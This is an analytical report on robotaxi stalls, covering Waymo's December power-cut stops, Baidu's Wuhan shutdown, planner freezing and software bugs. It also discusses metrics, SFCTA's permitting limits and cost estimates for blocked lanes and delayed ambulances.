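California DMV (2026) lists Waymo collisions on 19 and 24 December but none on the 20th. The list covers only test vehicles, so a crash involving a robotaxi in commercial service might not appear on it.

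Federal crash reports do cover the commercial fleet, but the public copies black out the day of the month. At least three describe Waymo crashes in San Francisco in December 2025 at times that would fall within the power cut:

- At 3:08 p.m., a pickup scraped a Waymo that had stopped on a narrow street to let it pass, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.
- At 5:12 p.m., a Waymo set off from a flashing red light and collided with a cable car that was passing it (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13454* (2026) gives the details).
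- At 6:35 p.m., a pickup hit a Waymo that had stopped partly across two lanes behind a queue of traffic, as described in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13541* (2026).

None of the three mentions a power cut or a request for remote assistance, and each could have happened on any day that month. Even if one happened on the 20th, it would not be good evidence that a stall caused a crash, because the cars had stopped for traffic or a signal.

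The power cut barely affected Waymo's published safety record. Waymo included that day's driverless miles in the 170.7 million it reported through December 2025, but its crash rates do not count the 1,593 stops. At the hearing in March, the company's Michael Magee began by saying that its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. That may well be true, but the supervisors had not called the hearing to discuss crashes. According to SFCTA, a bill in Congress, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to publish data on unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles.

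### Too many stops or too few reports

Waymo considers 1,593 stops too high a measure of its effect on traffic. The total may include cars that were stuck in ordinary congestion, waiting to merge or held up by other people's erratic driving. The number of successful crossings gives this some support. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of those signals without a long wait. The figure is also easy to misread. SFCTA's account of the hearing reported it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

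But Waymo gave no figure for an ordinary Saturday to show roughly how many such stops would have happened without the power cut. Its own cars also caused some of the congestion that it offers as an alternative explanation.

The city considers its count of 42 incidents far too low. It counted several calls about the same incident as one and left out complaints that gave no location. Most reports came from the public through 311, the city's non-emergency line. Transport staff also told each other about more blocked vehicles than they wrote down. The city recorded about one incident for every 38 of Waymo's stops.

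People sitting in gridlock may also have been quicker to complain than on a normal Saturday. That can explain only part of the increase, since 911 calls of all kinds were about 43% above the daily average while incidents with driverless cars rose sevenfold. Some of the 42 may have involved other companies' cars, although all seven public transport cases involved Waymos.

Waymo and the city can both be right about their own numbers. The number of stalls that did noticeable harm probably lies between 42 and 1,593. Data on the length and location of each stop, which Waymo has but the city does not, would narrow that range a great deal. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car themselves, while the city's records contain at least four.

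Whether the state needs new rules depends less on the exact count than on whether the same thing could happen again. Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge" and had already begun to fix the problems it found. Dark signals on that scale may have been new, but the city's strongest evidence against treating the event as a one-off is that the hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in all without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

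The city's main fear is a larger emergency with a larger fleet on the road. SFMTA (2026) asked regulators to consider what to expect of a company in proportion to its fleet and its resources for handling a fleet-wide failure. In the Reuters article that Insurance Journal carried, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, similarly argued for extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

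### What Waymo changed

The most important fix lets Waymo mark a region as blacked out. Jain told the hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo says this makes its cars cross these junctions more decisively.

During a blackout, the cars can make fewer checks without necessarily accepting more risk. When a car detects no light at a junction, the signal may have no power, or the cameras may have missed a working light. A missed light is dangerous because the car would treat the junction as a four-way stop while other drivers had a green light. Once a blackout has been reported, a missed light is a much less likely explanation.

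Still, nobody outside Waymo can tell how much safety the checks provided. The most useful figure would be how often an agent told a car not to go, and Waymo has not published it. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings led to a crash, that would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing, and agents had approved some of those crossings.

Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. On 20 December the company took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend its service. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing that it waited partly because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. An earlier alert would help only if somebody was prepared to act on it, by calling in more agents or parking cars before the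 queue formed.

Cooper admitted that "we did not perform well" in communicating with the city, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company promised an open line to officials during large events, gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort operational problems by urgency. It did not say when it would have more capacity to respond. These changes could help in any emergency. The blackout marking helps only with dark signals, and only if the message reaches the cars, which it might not if an earthquake brought down the mobile network.

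## Telling stalls caused by incentives from stalls caused by technical limits

After the power cut, Waymo changed its software so that its cars would cross dark junctions with fewer checks. At least some of the waiting on 20 December had therefore been a choice. By contrast, a robotaxi with a flat battery cannot move, whatever its stopping threshold. Most stalls are harder to classify, because the software has misread something and the company's decisions also affect whether the car stops and for how long.

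### How a planner freezes without any incentive

In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. A robot that has to cross a busy room predicts where each person will walk, then looks for a path that avoids them all. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain each prediction is, so the area each person might occupy grows. In a dense crowd these areas soon cover the whole room, so no path counts as safe. The robot then stops or makes a needless detour where a person would have walked straight through.

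Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions of where people will walk are not enough to prevent stalls. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was about to walk would find no gap in a group coming towards it shoulder to shoulder. It would have to go round them, even if they would happily have stepped aside. In one cafeteria example, a robot hit a wall while making way for people. The planner also needs a model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, so it has to predict everyone's movements together, including how they will respond to the robot.

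Trautman tested robot navigation in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. With nearly one person per square metre, a robot that modelled cooperation did about as well as one that a human steered remotely. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) reports that this planner also halted frequently.

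In the threshold model, a developer accepts more stalls to get fewer crashes, or the reverse. In the dining hall, however, a single flaw caused both halting and unsafe movement, and correcting it reduced both. Nobody had intended to make the robot overcautious, and the researchers did not risk losing a fleet permit.

### How newer planners differ

Models of cooperation were common in research on crowds by 2017, but driving software still varies. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig et al., 2025) distinguishes models that forecast each road user separately from models that forecast all of them jointly. Separate forecasts cannot capture how one driver's movements affect another's. According to *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026), a planner that makes its predictions before choosing its path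 can still freeze when merging, turning left across traffic or using a narrow passage.

Some newer planners predict how other drivers would respond to each move the car might make. This makes the car more assertive, but it can also make it too aggressive, because the planner may assume that everyone else will give way. The planner that Mustafa and colleagues propose also considers how much a small move would reveal about what other drivers will do, as a human driver does when inching forward during a merge to see whether anyone yields. In simulation, their planner was safer and more efficient than conventional ones.

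But simulated people can be more cooperative than real ones. Trautman and Patel tested a planner that never collided in one crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of real pedestrians. A developer that fixes freezing therefore has to decide how much its cars should rely on other people to cooperate, and incentives can affect that decision. Incentives can also affect training, because somebody has to choose the reward a robot receives as it learns. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, lists two remedies for freezing that change this reward.

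The freezing robot problem is a plausible explanation for stalls in merging traffic or among pedestrians. It explains much less about why a car stops at a flooded street, where the obstacle is water rather than people who could make way.

### Stalls caused by bugs

Ordinary programming errors can also leave a car stuck. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests on version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They found 520 failures and traced them to 15 causes. At least 156 of the failures left the car immobile.

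Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it. At a stop sign, a routine removes the wall once the car may go. But if the software recalculates the route after the car's front end has crossed the stop line, it no longer classifies the car as being at a stop sign. The routine therefore never runs, and the car stays stopped permanently. In another test, a car could not change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and the software allowed at most 3.8.

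Fear of lawsuits seems unlikely to have produced either error. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes and saw no side effects, so removing these stalls did not seem to require accepting more crashes.

Another fault is less clear-cut. Apollo forbids lane changes near junctions, so a car can get stuck behind a stopped vehicle there. Baidu's documentation describes a function that finds a new route after a long wait, but the code the team examined lacked it. Baidu had evidently thought about the problem, and a company that had to pay for long stalls would have had more reason to finish the solution. The tests cannot show whether Baidu's commercial taxis have the same fault.

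### Three decisions behind a stall

Incentives can affect three separate decisions:

- The threshold: how much crash risk makes the car stop.
- Recovery: how much the company spends on getting stopped cars moving, including remote staff, retrieval crews, spare battery charge and backup communications.
- Deployment: whether the company sends cars into conditions that it has not yet taught them to handle.

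A car that can't interpret a scene can still stall partly because of incentives, if the company saved money on recovery or deployed the car too early. For example, two Waymos held up a woman for 50 minutes. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that her video showed them standing still through ten green lights, but the video doesn't show why they stopped. A technical limit might explain the first few minutes, but it poorly explains why nobody had moved the cars by the time she called 911.

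Kröger and Brettin point out that regulations require a car to reach a minimal risk condition but do not specify how it should get out of one. They consider moving the car to the shoulder, driving it slowly to another place or returning it to traffic, depending on a check of its condition. They think this is technically feasible but expect outside help to be indispensable, at least while fleets are growing. A company that knows its cars may need help can still choose how much to provide.

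San Francisco's police officers and firefighters provide some of the roadside help for stalled driverless cars for free. Gioino reported that the city's emergency management director described them as "default roadside assistance". Each time they move a car, the company has less need of its own crew.

### A survey that sorts failures by perception, planning and control

The June 2026 survey *When Stopping Fails* is the most systematic attempt to sort these incidents. Tandon and colleagues label each of 11 cases as a failure of perception, planning or control, or a combination. Control appears in seven cases, planning in six and perception in five.

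These counts are weak evidence of which failures are most common. The cases come from press reports and public records, and the survey describes them as a small sample. Five come from a single California legislative hearing. Four of the 11 are not really stalls, including one in which police pulled over a car for driving at night without headlights and another in which a food-delivery robot got in the way of a fire truck.

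The labels are also inferences by outsiders without access to vehicle logs. Tandon and colleagues classify about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach as a failure of control, but the cars might equally have lost a shared connection.

The main difficulty in studying incentives is that all three labels are technical. If a company set its threshold for stopping too low in order to avoid lawsuits, the resulting stalls would look like planning failures, and so would stalls caused by an honest mistake in the planner. A survey based on these labels could not distinguish the two causes, even with thousands of cases.

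### What caused the best-known stalls

Reading human instructions is technically difficult. Tandon and colleagues cite software that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, bad weather or a partly hidden officer could make the task much harder. Tandon and colleagues also cite an independent review that found some commercial robotaxis can now respond to police gestures.

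Different incentives could have led a company to employ more remote staff, or to make more use of the lane-closure data that American road agencies publish. That data has gaps, so it would have prevented only some stalls. Different incentives could not have produced perfect gesture recognition on demand.

Baidu's failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 began when cars lost contact with the company's cloud servers, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese report published 100 days later. It gives the number of cars as 80 to 100, slightly below other reports. Losing contact triggered the cars' minimal-risk routine, and they stopped where they were, some on the city's ring roads. Several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. Trapped passengers got no effective help from the cars' SOS buttons and phones.

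Police initially attributed the incident to a system failure. Baidu had not published the specific cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the cars' sensors and computers were still working, stopping in the lane was a design choice. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over. A draft mandatory standard in China, completed in June, would require driving systems to handle failures of communications or remote assistance on their own. A developer that expected to pay heavily for a mass stall would probably have built this ability before running such a large fleet.

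Baidu eventually lost about four months of service in Wuhan, its largest fully driverless area in China, and resumed in August only in outer districts. China had begun to authorise robotaxis again in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). These losses can change what developers do next, but they could have affected the original design only if Baidu had foreseen them.

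Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several of the Waymos stranded after San Francisco's 4 July fireworks had run out of charge, and crews had to tow them. Cautious driving cannot explain a flat battery. But the fireworks were planned, so Waymo could have sent its cars out with more charge or kept them away from the area. Either would have cost it fares on a busy night.

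Flat batteries were only part of the problem. Many people nearby lost phone service, and Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that even with a good signal, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and did not say how many cars had flat batteries, how many had lost contact and how many were stuck in traffic.

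At least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks that weekend, and one caught fire. A low threshold for stopping would have made them more likely to stop, so a better explanation is that their software failed to recognise the danger.

On the morning of 18 November 2026, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo stopped in front of it and blocked one of the few lanes drivers could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Another passenger had spent an hour and a half on a trip across the city, during which his car pulled over about ten times and he became unable to reach support. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet, then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

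Caution about water was reasonable. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater that same morning, and a robotaxi cannot easily judge how deep water is. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars earlier in the year after some drove into floods. In one of those incidents, a passenger escaped through a window (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). The recall may have led Waymo to make its cars stop more readily at water. That would be a clear example of a penalty lowering the threshold for stopping, but no published evidence connects the recall to the November stalls.

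The deployment decision is easier to judge because Waymo soon changed it. Its cars were probably no better at handling floods five days later, when the company announced that it would pause rides before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

Tandon and colleagues classify the March 2026 obstruction of an ambulance in Austin as a failure of perception and planning. They suggest that cars should plan to leave room for emergency vehicles and that responders should have a way to communicate with the cars. Their account relies on a news report, which leaves at least two possibilities. The car may not have recognised the ambulance, or it may have recognised it and rejected every way of moving aside. A higher threshold could have helped only if one of those rejected moves was safe. Retrieval crews would have made no difference because the obstruction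 lasted only about a minute. Keeping robotaxis out of the area would have worked only if someone had told the company in time.

The table gives a judgment on each cause, based on what is public.

| Cause | Could a higher threshold have helped? | Could more spending on recovery have helped? | Could a different deployment decision have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread gesture or closure | Sometimes, but the car might drive into the closure | Yes, through faster answers from staff | Yes, if the company knew about the closure |
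| Lost connection, Wuhan | No, but a routine for pulling over could have | Yes, through a backup link and more crews | Yes, by waiting until cars could cope alone |
| Bug, as in the Apollo tests | No | Yes, by shortening the stall | Yes, through more testing before release |
| Flat battery, 4 July | No | Yes, through more spare charge | Yes |
| Flood, 18 November | Only in shallow water | Yes | Yes |
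| Blocked ambulance, Austin | Only if the car rejected a safe move | Probably not | Only with very early warning |

More spending on recovery or a different deployment decision could have helped with most of these causes, while the threshold for stopping mattered in fewer of them. Incentives are most likely to have affected the spending and deployment decisions, which critics overlook if they attribute every stall to software that stops too readily.

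### How to diagnose a single stall

An investigator with the company's logs could work through four steps.

1. Find out what triggered the stop. If the battery was flat or the connection failed, the threshold for crash risk is irrelevant, so go straight to step 3.
2. Replay the scene in simulation with the same sensor data and a higher threshold. If the car gets through safely in nearly every run, the threshold caused the stop. If it often drives into a closure or hits someone, the software misunderstood the scene. If it never finds a path, look for a bug or a freezing planner.
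3. Divide the length of the stall into the time the car waited for a remote answer, the time until a crew arrived and the time the crew took to move it. Compare each with an ordinary day. Long waits point to recovery.
4. Check what the company knew beforehand. An earlier incident of the same kind, a weather forecast or an unfinished repair would suggest that it deployed the car too soon.

A single stall may have both technical and non-technical causes. A car might stop at confusing roadworks because its software cannot read the cones, which is a technical limit. But it might be there only because the company ignored a notice of the works, and it might wait 20 minutes because all the remote staff are busy.

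Checking how often remote agents correct a car's plan is easier than running simulations. If agents approve the car's own plan 999 times out of 1,000, the car could usually have gone ahead without them, and the check was mostly caution. If they correct the plan one time in five, the car needs the help. Companies presumably have these figures.

A stall caused by the car's threshold for stopping does not prove a bad incentive, because society may want the threshold set at that level. To show that incentives mattered, an investigator would need to see the company's behaviour change when the consequences it faced for crashes or stalls changed.

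### Whether stalls fall when they become costly

If stalls become fewer or shorter soon after a regulator starts to count or punish them, the company probably could have prevented or shortened some of them earlier. The type of change would help identify the cause. Shorter stalls with no change in their number would suggest that the company is spending more on recovering stalled cars. Fewer stalls and more crashes would suggest that it has raised the threshold for stopping. Fewer stalls because the cars stay off the road in storms would suggest a change in deployment.

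California should be the best place to look, but outsiders cannot see a trend without published totals for ordinary quarters. The state's new rules also let police cite the companies. Mass stalls still followed in July and November, but those two days do not show whether the everyday stall rate fell.

Some weaker evidence suggests that companies respond to complaints. According to Maxwell, Waymo told CNN that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than 50%. Many of these calls were about people who had fallen asleep in the back and would not get out. These calls are not stalls, but they burden the same police and fire departments. Waymo's decision to pause before the late November storm is more relevant, and it came within days of very bad publicity.

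China may provide a better test. If the draft standard takes effect and Baidu's cars start to pull over when they lose their connection, with the same sensors as before, then the stalls in Wuhan were avoidable. But Baidu lost four months of business, which gives it a strong reason to make this change even without the standard, so the change couldn't be attributed to the standard alone.

### Whether bolder software needs new sensors

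A developer might argue that its cars stop because their perception systems are not good enough. This is less convincing if a software update removes the stalls. But the update might have either allowed riskier driving or improved perception, so the crash rate has to be checked too.

The best controlled evidence comes from *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study by researchers at Toyota and the University of North Texas. They retrained a planner that other researchers had released in several ways, always with the same camera input, and tested each version on 90 events.

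| Training | Events with a stall | Events with an at-fault collision | Events with a traffic violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner as released | 10.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Imitation of human drivers | 0% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Imitation, then rewards for good plans | 0% | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| Imitation, then rewards for good driving | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Rewards for good driving, without imitation | 14.1% | 0.7% | 0% |

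Imitation alone removed the stalls but nearly doubled the collisions, much as a higher threshold would. Rewards for good driving without imitation led to more stalls and fewer collisions. Only combining imitation with rewards reduced both stalls and collisions.

Much of this happens because a plan can score well and still lead to bad driving. The planner makes a new plan about every half-second, so the car carries out only the start of each one. If the start is slightly too fast, the score for the whole plan hardly changes, but the car repeats the error every time it replans and keeps gaining speed. The more successful training scored the resulting driving and compared the start of each plan with how humans change speed.

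The rise from 4.4% to 7.8% represents an increase from only four collisions to seven, and in half of the events the released planner had already failed another test. Each event lasted four seconds, far too short to show a 15-minute stall. In a second set of 180 events, imitation alone cut stalls from 28.3% to zero and collisions from 10.6% to 4.4%.

Even so, the experiment shows that a planner can stall often for reasons unrelated to its sensors or to fear of a lawsuit. It also shows that a fall in stalls is ambiguous by itself, because the version with the most collisions never stalled. A regulator that looked only at stalls would have ranked that version joint best.

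Waymo has made its cars bolder on real roads at least twice. It made them drive more assertively in 2025, and it reduced their checks at dark signals after the power cut. The company described both as changes to the cars' behavior, not sensor upgrades. Without stall and crash rates from before and after each change, nobody outside Waymo can tell which row of the table each one resembles.

### Differences between cities

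Companies may also behave differently where the rules differ. In an invented example, one city starts charging for stalls, and its stall rate falls from 10 to 6 per 10,000 miles. Over the same period, the rate in a city without a charge falls from 9 to 8. The charge seems to have prevented three stalls per 10,000 miles, because the rate would probably have fallen by one anyway.

This comparison works better for decisions a company can make city by city, such as hiring a retrieval crew or stopping service during storms, than for changes to driving software, which may be the same everywhere. If a charge in San Francisco led Waymo to raise the threshold across its whole fleet, stalls would fall in Phoenix too, and the comparison would understate the effect. A fall in only one city therefore suggests a change in recovery or deployment, unless the company adjusts its software locally.

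No such comparison appears to exist for stalls. China suspended permits and California did not, but comparing Wuhan with San Francisco would not isolate the effect of that difference, because the companies, the software and the failures also differed.

### What engineers have told the public

Engineers' statements give some support to all three levels. Waymo's Chris Ludwick called for more assertive cars and Chinmay Jain mentioned a cautious approach, and both remarks concern something close to the threshold. Koopman's criticisms of Waymo were mainly about recovery. Sam Cooper's explanation of why the company did not suspend its service sooner during the power cut concerns deployment.

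None of them said that fear of lawsuits or penalties had made the cars stop too readily. Company engineers would have little reason to admit this in public, so their silence is weak evidence against that explanation. Internal records would be much more informative, particularly if they showed a company citing legal risk as its reason for rejecting software that stalled less and was just as safe. No such record is known to be public.

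## Building a measure that includes harm from stalls

Crash rates leave out most of the harm that stalls cause, and California's stall reports do not show how many people each stall delays. Anyone who builds a better measure has to decide what to count, what to divide it by, what to compare it with, and whether to add stall harm to crash harm or report it separately.

### What to count

The number of stalls is the easiest measure to collect, but it gives a two-minute stall the same weight as a 50-minute one. Total minutes stopped is better, though it still understates the harm from long stalls because the queue keeps growing while the car is stopped.

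Suppose a robotaxi blocks the only lane in its direction. Vehicles arrive at a rate λ, leave at a rate μ once the lane reopens, and the stall lasts for a time T. The total delay to the drivers behind is

(λT² / 2) × μ / (μ − λ).

If five vehicles arrive each minute and 15 can leave each minute once the stall ends, a two-minute stall delays drivers by a total of 15 minutes. A ten-minute stall is five times as long but causes 375 minutes of delay, which is 25 times as much.

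A measure of harm from stalls could count the time people lose, treating a bus with 40 passengers as 40 people. It would need traffic data for each place and time, so it would always be an estimate.

The measure should count blocked emergency crews separately, because traffic data will not show how a delay harmed a patient. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitively showed harm to anyone. Eleven came from in and around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with a very high number of emergency calls, and a citywide rate would hide that concentration. Goswami (2026), in *Safety metrics and autonomous vehicle deployment*, reports that a quarter of the incidents in Austin's public log from July 2023 to June 2026 involved robotaxis that blocked traffic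 or ignored police directions. Such logs depend on busy people reporting what they see. They should also record the minutes lost, so that a 40-minute obstruction isn't counted the same as a one-minute one.

### What to divide by

Dividing stalls by miles driven lets a reader compare the stall rate with the crash rate. But a company that adds a million easy freeway miles lowers its rate even if its cars stall downtown as often as before. Stalls per trip are more useful to a passenger, and stalls per hour on the road are fairer to a fleet that spends its day in slow traffic. Stalls per mile, calculated separately for each type of road, are probably the best measure for comparing companies.

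A city also needs the total number of stops, not just the rate. In a simulation by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport planners, a hypothetical company's rate of stops longer than two minutes roughly halved over nine years, but its monthly number of such stops rose from at most 25 to about 400 because the fleet drove much more. A quarterly average can also hide a disastrous afternoon, so the worst day should be reported separately.

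### What to compare it with

Even for crashes, how safe driverless cars look can depend on which human drivers they are compared with. SFCTA's proposed limit, a placeholder, is the national average of 75 injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, which would be just under the limit if each crash injured one person, but could exceed it because one crash can injure several. Yet by Waymo's own comparison, its injury-crash rate is 82% lower than that of local human drivers. SFCTA acknowledges that national rates may not suit a particular city.

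No comparable figure seems to exist for human-driven vehicles. Researchers could estimate one by using traffic cameras to record how often these vehicles block traffic lanes, and for how long. They should include breakdowns and double-parked delivery vans, because a stopped van delays the people behind it as much as a stopped robotaxi does. Leaving these out would hold robotaxis to a standard that human drivers don't meet.

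For mass stalls and blocked ambulances, fixed limits make more sense than a comparison with the average for human drivers. Hundreds of human drivers do not stop at once when a server fails, and a firefighter can usually shout at a human driver to move.

### San Francisco's permitting framework

The most detailed proposal is SFCTA's permitting framework, which the agency's board adopted in 2025. A company would start by testing with safety drivers, run a driverless pilot, and then move through three commercial stages with larger fleets, busier areas and higher speeds. It could enter each stage only after driving enough miles and keeping its crashes and stalls below set limits.

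| Stage to enter | Miles needed first | Stops over 2 minutes | Stops over 15 minutes | Retrievals | First responders obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless pilot | 2 million with a safety driver | 500,000 | 50,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Commercial 1 | 1 million driverless | 167,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Commercial 2 | 2 million driverless | 25,000 | 2,500 | 400 | 400 |
| Commercial 3 | 5 million driverless | 12,500 | 1,300 | 200 | 200 |

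The limits are expressed per 100 million miles. The strictest work out to one stop of over two minutes every 8,000 miles and one retrieval every 500,000 miles. These limits are also placeholders, and SFCTA explains them as approximate numbers of events per day or week, not as amounts of harm.

The framework counts a stop if the car stays in a travel lane when conditions "require vehicle flow". Unlike the CPUC's category, it includes stops where the car recovers without help. Someone still has to judge whether traffic required the car to move.

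SFCTA tested the framework on Omicron, the invented company in its simulation. Omicron had one minor crash in its first 309,000 driverless miles. That rate, 324 per 100 million miles, was far above the limit of 132 and put the company on provisional status. One crash is very weak evidence about a fleet, but Omicron also had 63 stops of more than two minutes over the same miles, enough for a fairly reliable rate.

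Stall rates can therefore reveal a change in a fleet much sooner than crash rates. Detecting a 10% difference in injury crashes required 2.2 billion miles per software version. By the same standards, a fleet at the strictest stall limit would need about 12 million miles to detect a 10% difference in stalls. It would need more in practice, because stalls often come in clusters.

The stall limit also delayed Omicron, which could otherwise have entered the last stage in October 2025 but had to wait until April 2027 for its rate of two-minute stops to fall below 12,500. A real mass stall would make the limit much harder to meet. The 1,593 stops that Waymo reported for the day of the power cut would use up the strictest allowance for about 13 million miles.

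SFCTA's framework would let regulators consider the circumstances before demoting a company or revoking its permit. But SFCTA cannot issue permits itself, so the framework can take effect only if the state adopts it. In its *Comments to CA DMV Draft AV Regulations* (2025), SFCTA objected that the DMV could suspend a permit over "unreasonable risk" without having defined how much risk was unreasonable, and urged the DMV to adopt clear thresholds.

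### A driving test that grades caution

A regulator could also test cars before they reach the street. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an outside examiner can run without seeing the software.

The first resembles a driving exam. It covers skills such as turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian, with easy and hard cases chosen from data on human driving. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once. The examiner also grades its caution on a five-point scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, based on measurements such as how much room it leaves and how long it waits after a pedestrian has cleared its path. Leaving too little room can frighten people even if nobody gets hurt, while leaving too much slows traffic. Braking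 harder or earlier than other drivers expect can also cause rear-end crashes.

The second test puts the car in a simulated town. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour by other drivers far more common than it really is, then gives each resulting crash less weight to correct for this. This lets it estimate a crash rate without simulating hundreds of millions of uneventful miles.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed on six of 14 skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles in the simulated town, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It was mostly over-cautious on the skills it passed:

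- When another car cut in, it overreacted in 81% of cases.
- It kept too far from a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane in 67% of cases.
- After a pedestrian had left a crosswalk, it waited several seconds too long in 71% of cases.

Before left turns across traffic, the software was ultra-conservative in 66% of cases, yet it still collided in 2.6% and failed. This supports the earlier evidence that the same weak software can cause both needless hesitation and crashes.

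The caution grades do not affect whether a car passes. Autoware passed the skill of cruising behind another car even though it was graded ultra-conservative in every case. The simulated town also exposed two kinds of stall that would not raise the crash rate. In one, the car got stuck in a roundabout after changing its path to avoid another vehicle, a bug that the developers later fixed. In the other, it stopped in a junction to yield to a car that had a red light.

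Liu and colleagues excluded congestion from their study and called for separate ways to evaluate it. An examiner could start by reporting the share of simulated laps in which the car gets stuck. That would not measure remote assistance or retrieval, which determine how long many real stalls last. The tests also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so they are weak evidence about stalls caused by poor perception. Autoware may also be much worse than commercial systems.

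### What draft and existing standards cover

The engineering body IEEE has been drafting P3474, its *Standard for Human Intentions and Artificial Intelligence Alignment in Autonomous Driving Agent*, since 2024. The standard is meant to define a minimum set of scenarios and ways to evaluate whether a car behaves as people intend. It would classify behaviour in each scenario as expected, unexpected but acceptable, or unacceptable, according to IEEE's *Call for Contributions*.

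For example, if an ambulance comes up behind a robotaxi on a narrow street, the expected behaviour could be pulling into a driveway, with driving on to the next gap acceptable and staying put unacceptable. Grading behaviour this way would be a useful addition to a test that fails cars only for collisions. But test scenarios don't measure how often a car stalls in a city, so P3474 could complement a stall rate but not replace one.

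SAE's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a set of measures for automated driving. It treats fallback behaviour, which is what a car does when it can no longer continue normally, as important but out of scope.

### Pricing a ten-minute stall

Suppose a robotaxi blocks the only lane in its direction for ten minutes. As before, five vehicles arrive each minute and 15 a minute can leave once the lane clears, so drivers lose 375 minutes in total. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $29.15 for an hour of one vehicle's time, which puts the drivers' loss at $182. A bus with 40 passengers arrives two minutes into the stall and is delayed by nearly nine minutes. At the federal value of $21.80 per passenger-hour, that costs the passengers $126.

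The harm from delaying an ambulance is much harder to estimate. On the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops and the fire department recorded three affected emergency responses, or about one for every 530 stops. That day had unusually many emergency calls, so the middle case below assumes one affected response per 1,000 stops. It also assumes that the ambulance loses five minutes and that one call in 50 is a cardiac arrest or equally urgent.

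A common rule of thumb in emergency medicine is that without CPR, a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute before defibrillation. CPR slows the decline, and many patients have little chance left by the time an ambulance would normally arrive, so the middle case uses three points a minute. A five-minute delay then lowers such a patient's chance of survival by 15 points. At $9.4 million per death, the expected harm is $28,200 for each blocked ambulance and $28 for each stall.

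The low case has two vehicles a minute, the state's lower value of $22.85 per vehicle-hour and no bus. One stall in 10,000 blocks an ambulance, one call in 100 is urgent, and the patient loses one point a minute. The high case has ten vehicles a minute and 20 more people waiting for the bus at later stops, and their waiting time counts double under federal guidance. One stall in 100 blocks an ambulance, one call in 20 is urgent, and the patient loses eight points a minute. The high case also values a death at $14 million, because USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* provides for updates as prices and incomes rise.

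| Expected harm from one stall | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' time | $44 | $182 | $729 |
| Bus passengers' time | $0 | $126 | $271 |
| Delayed ambulance | Under $1 | $28 | $2,800 |
| Total | $44 | $336 | $3,800 |

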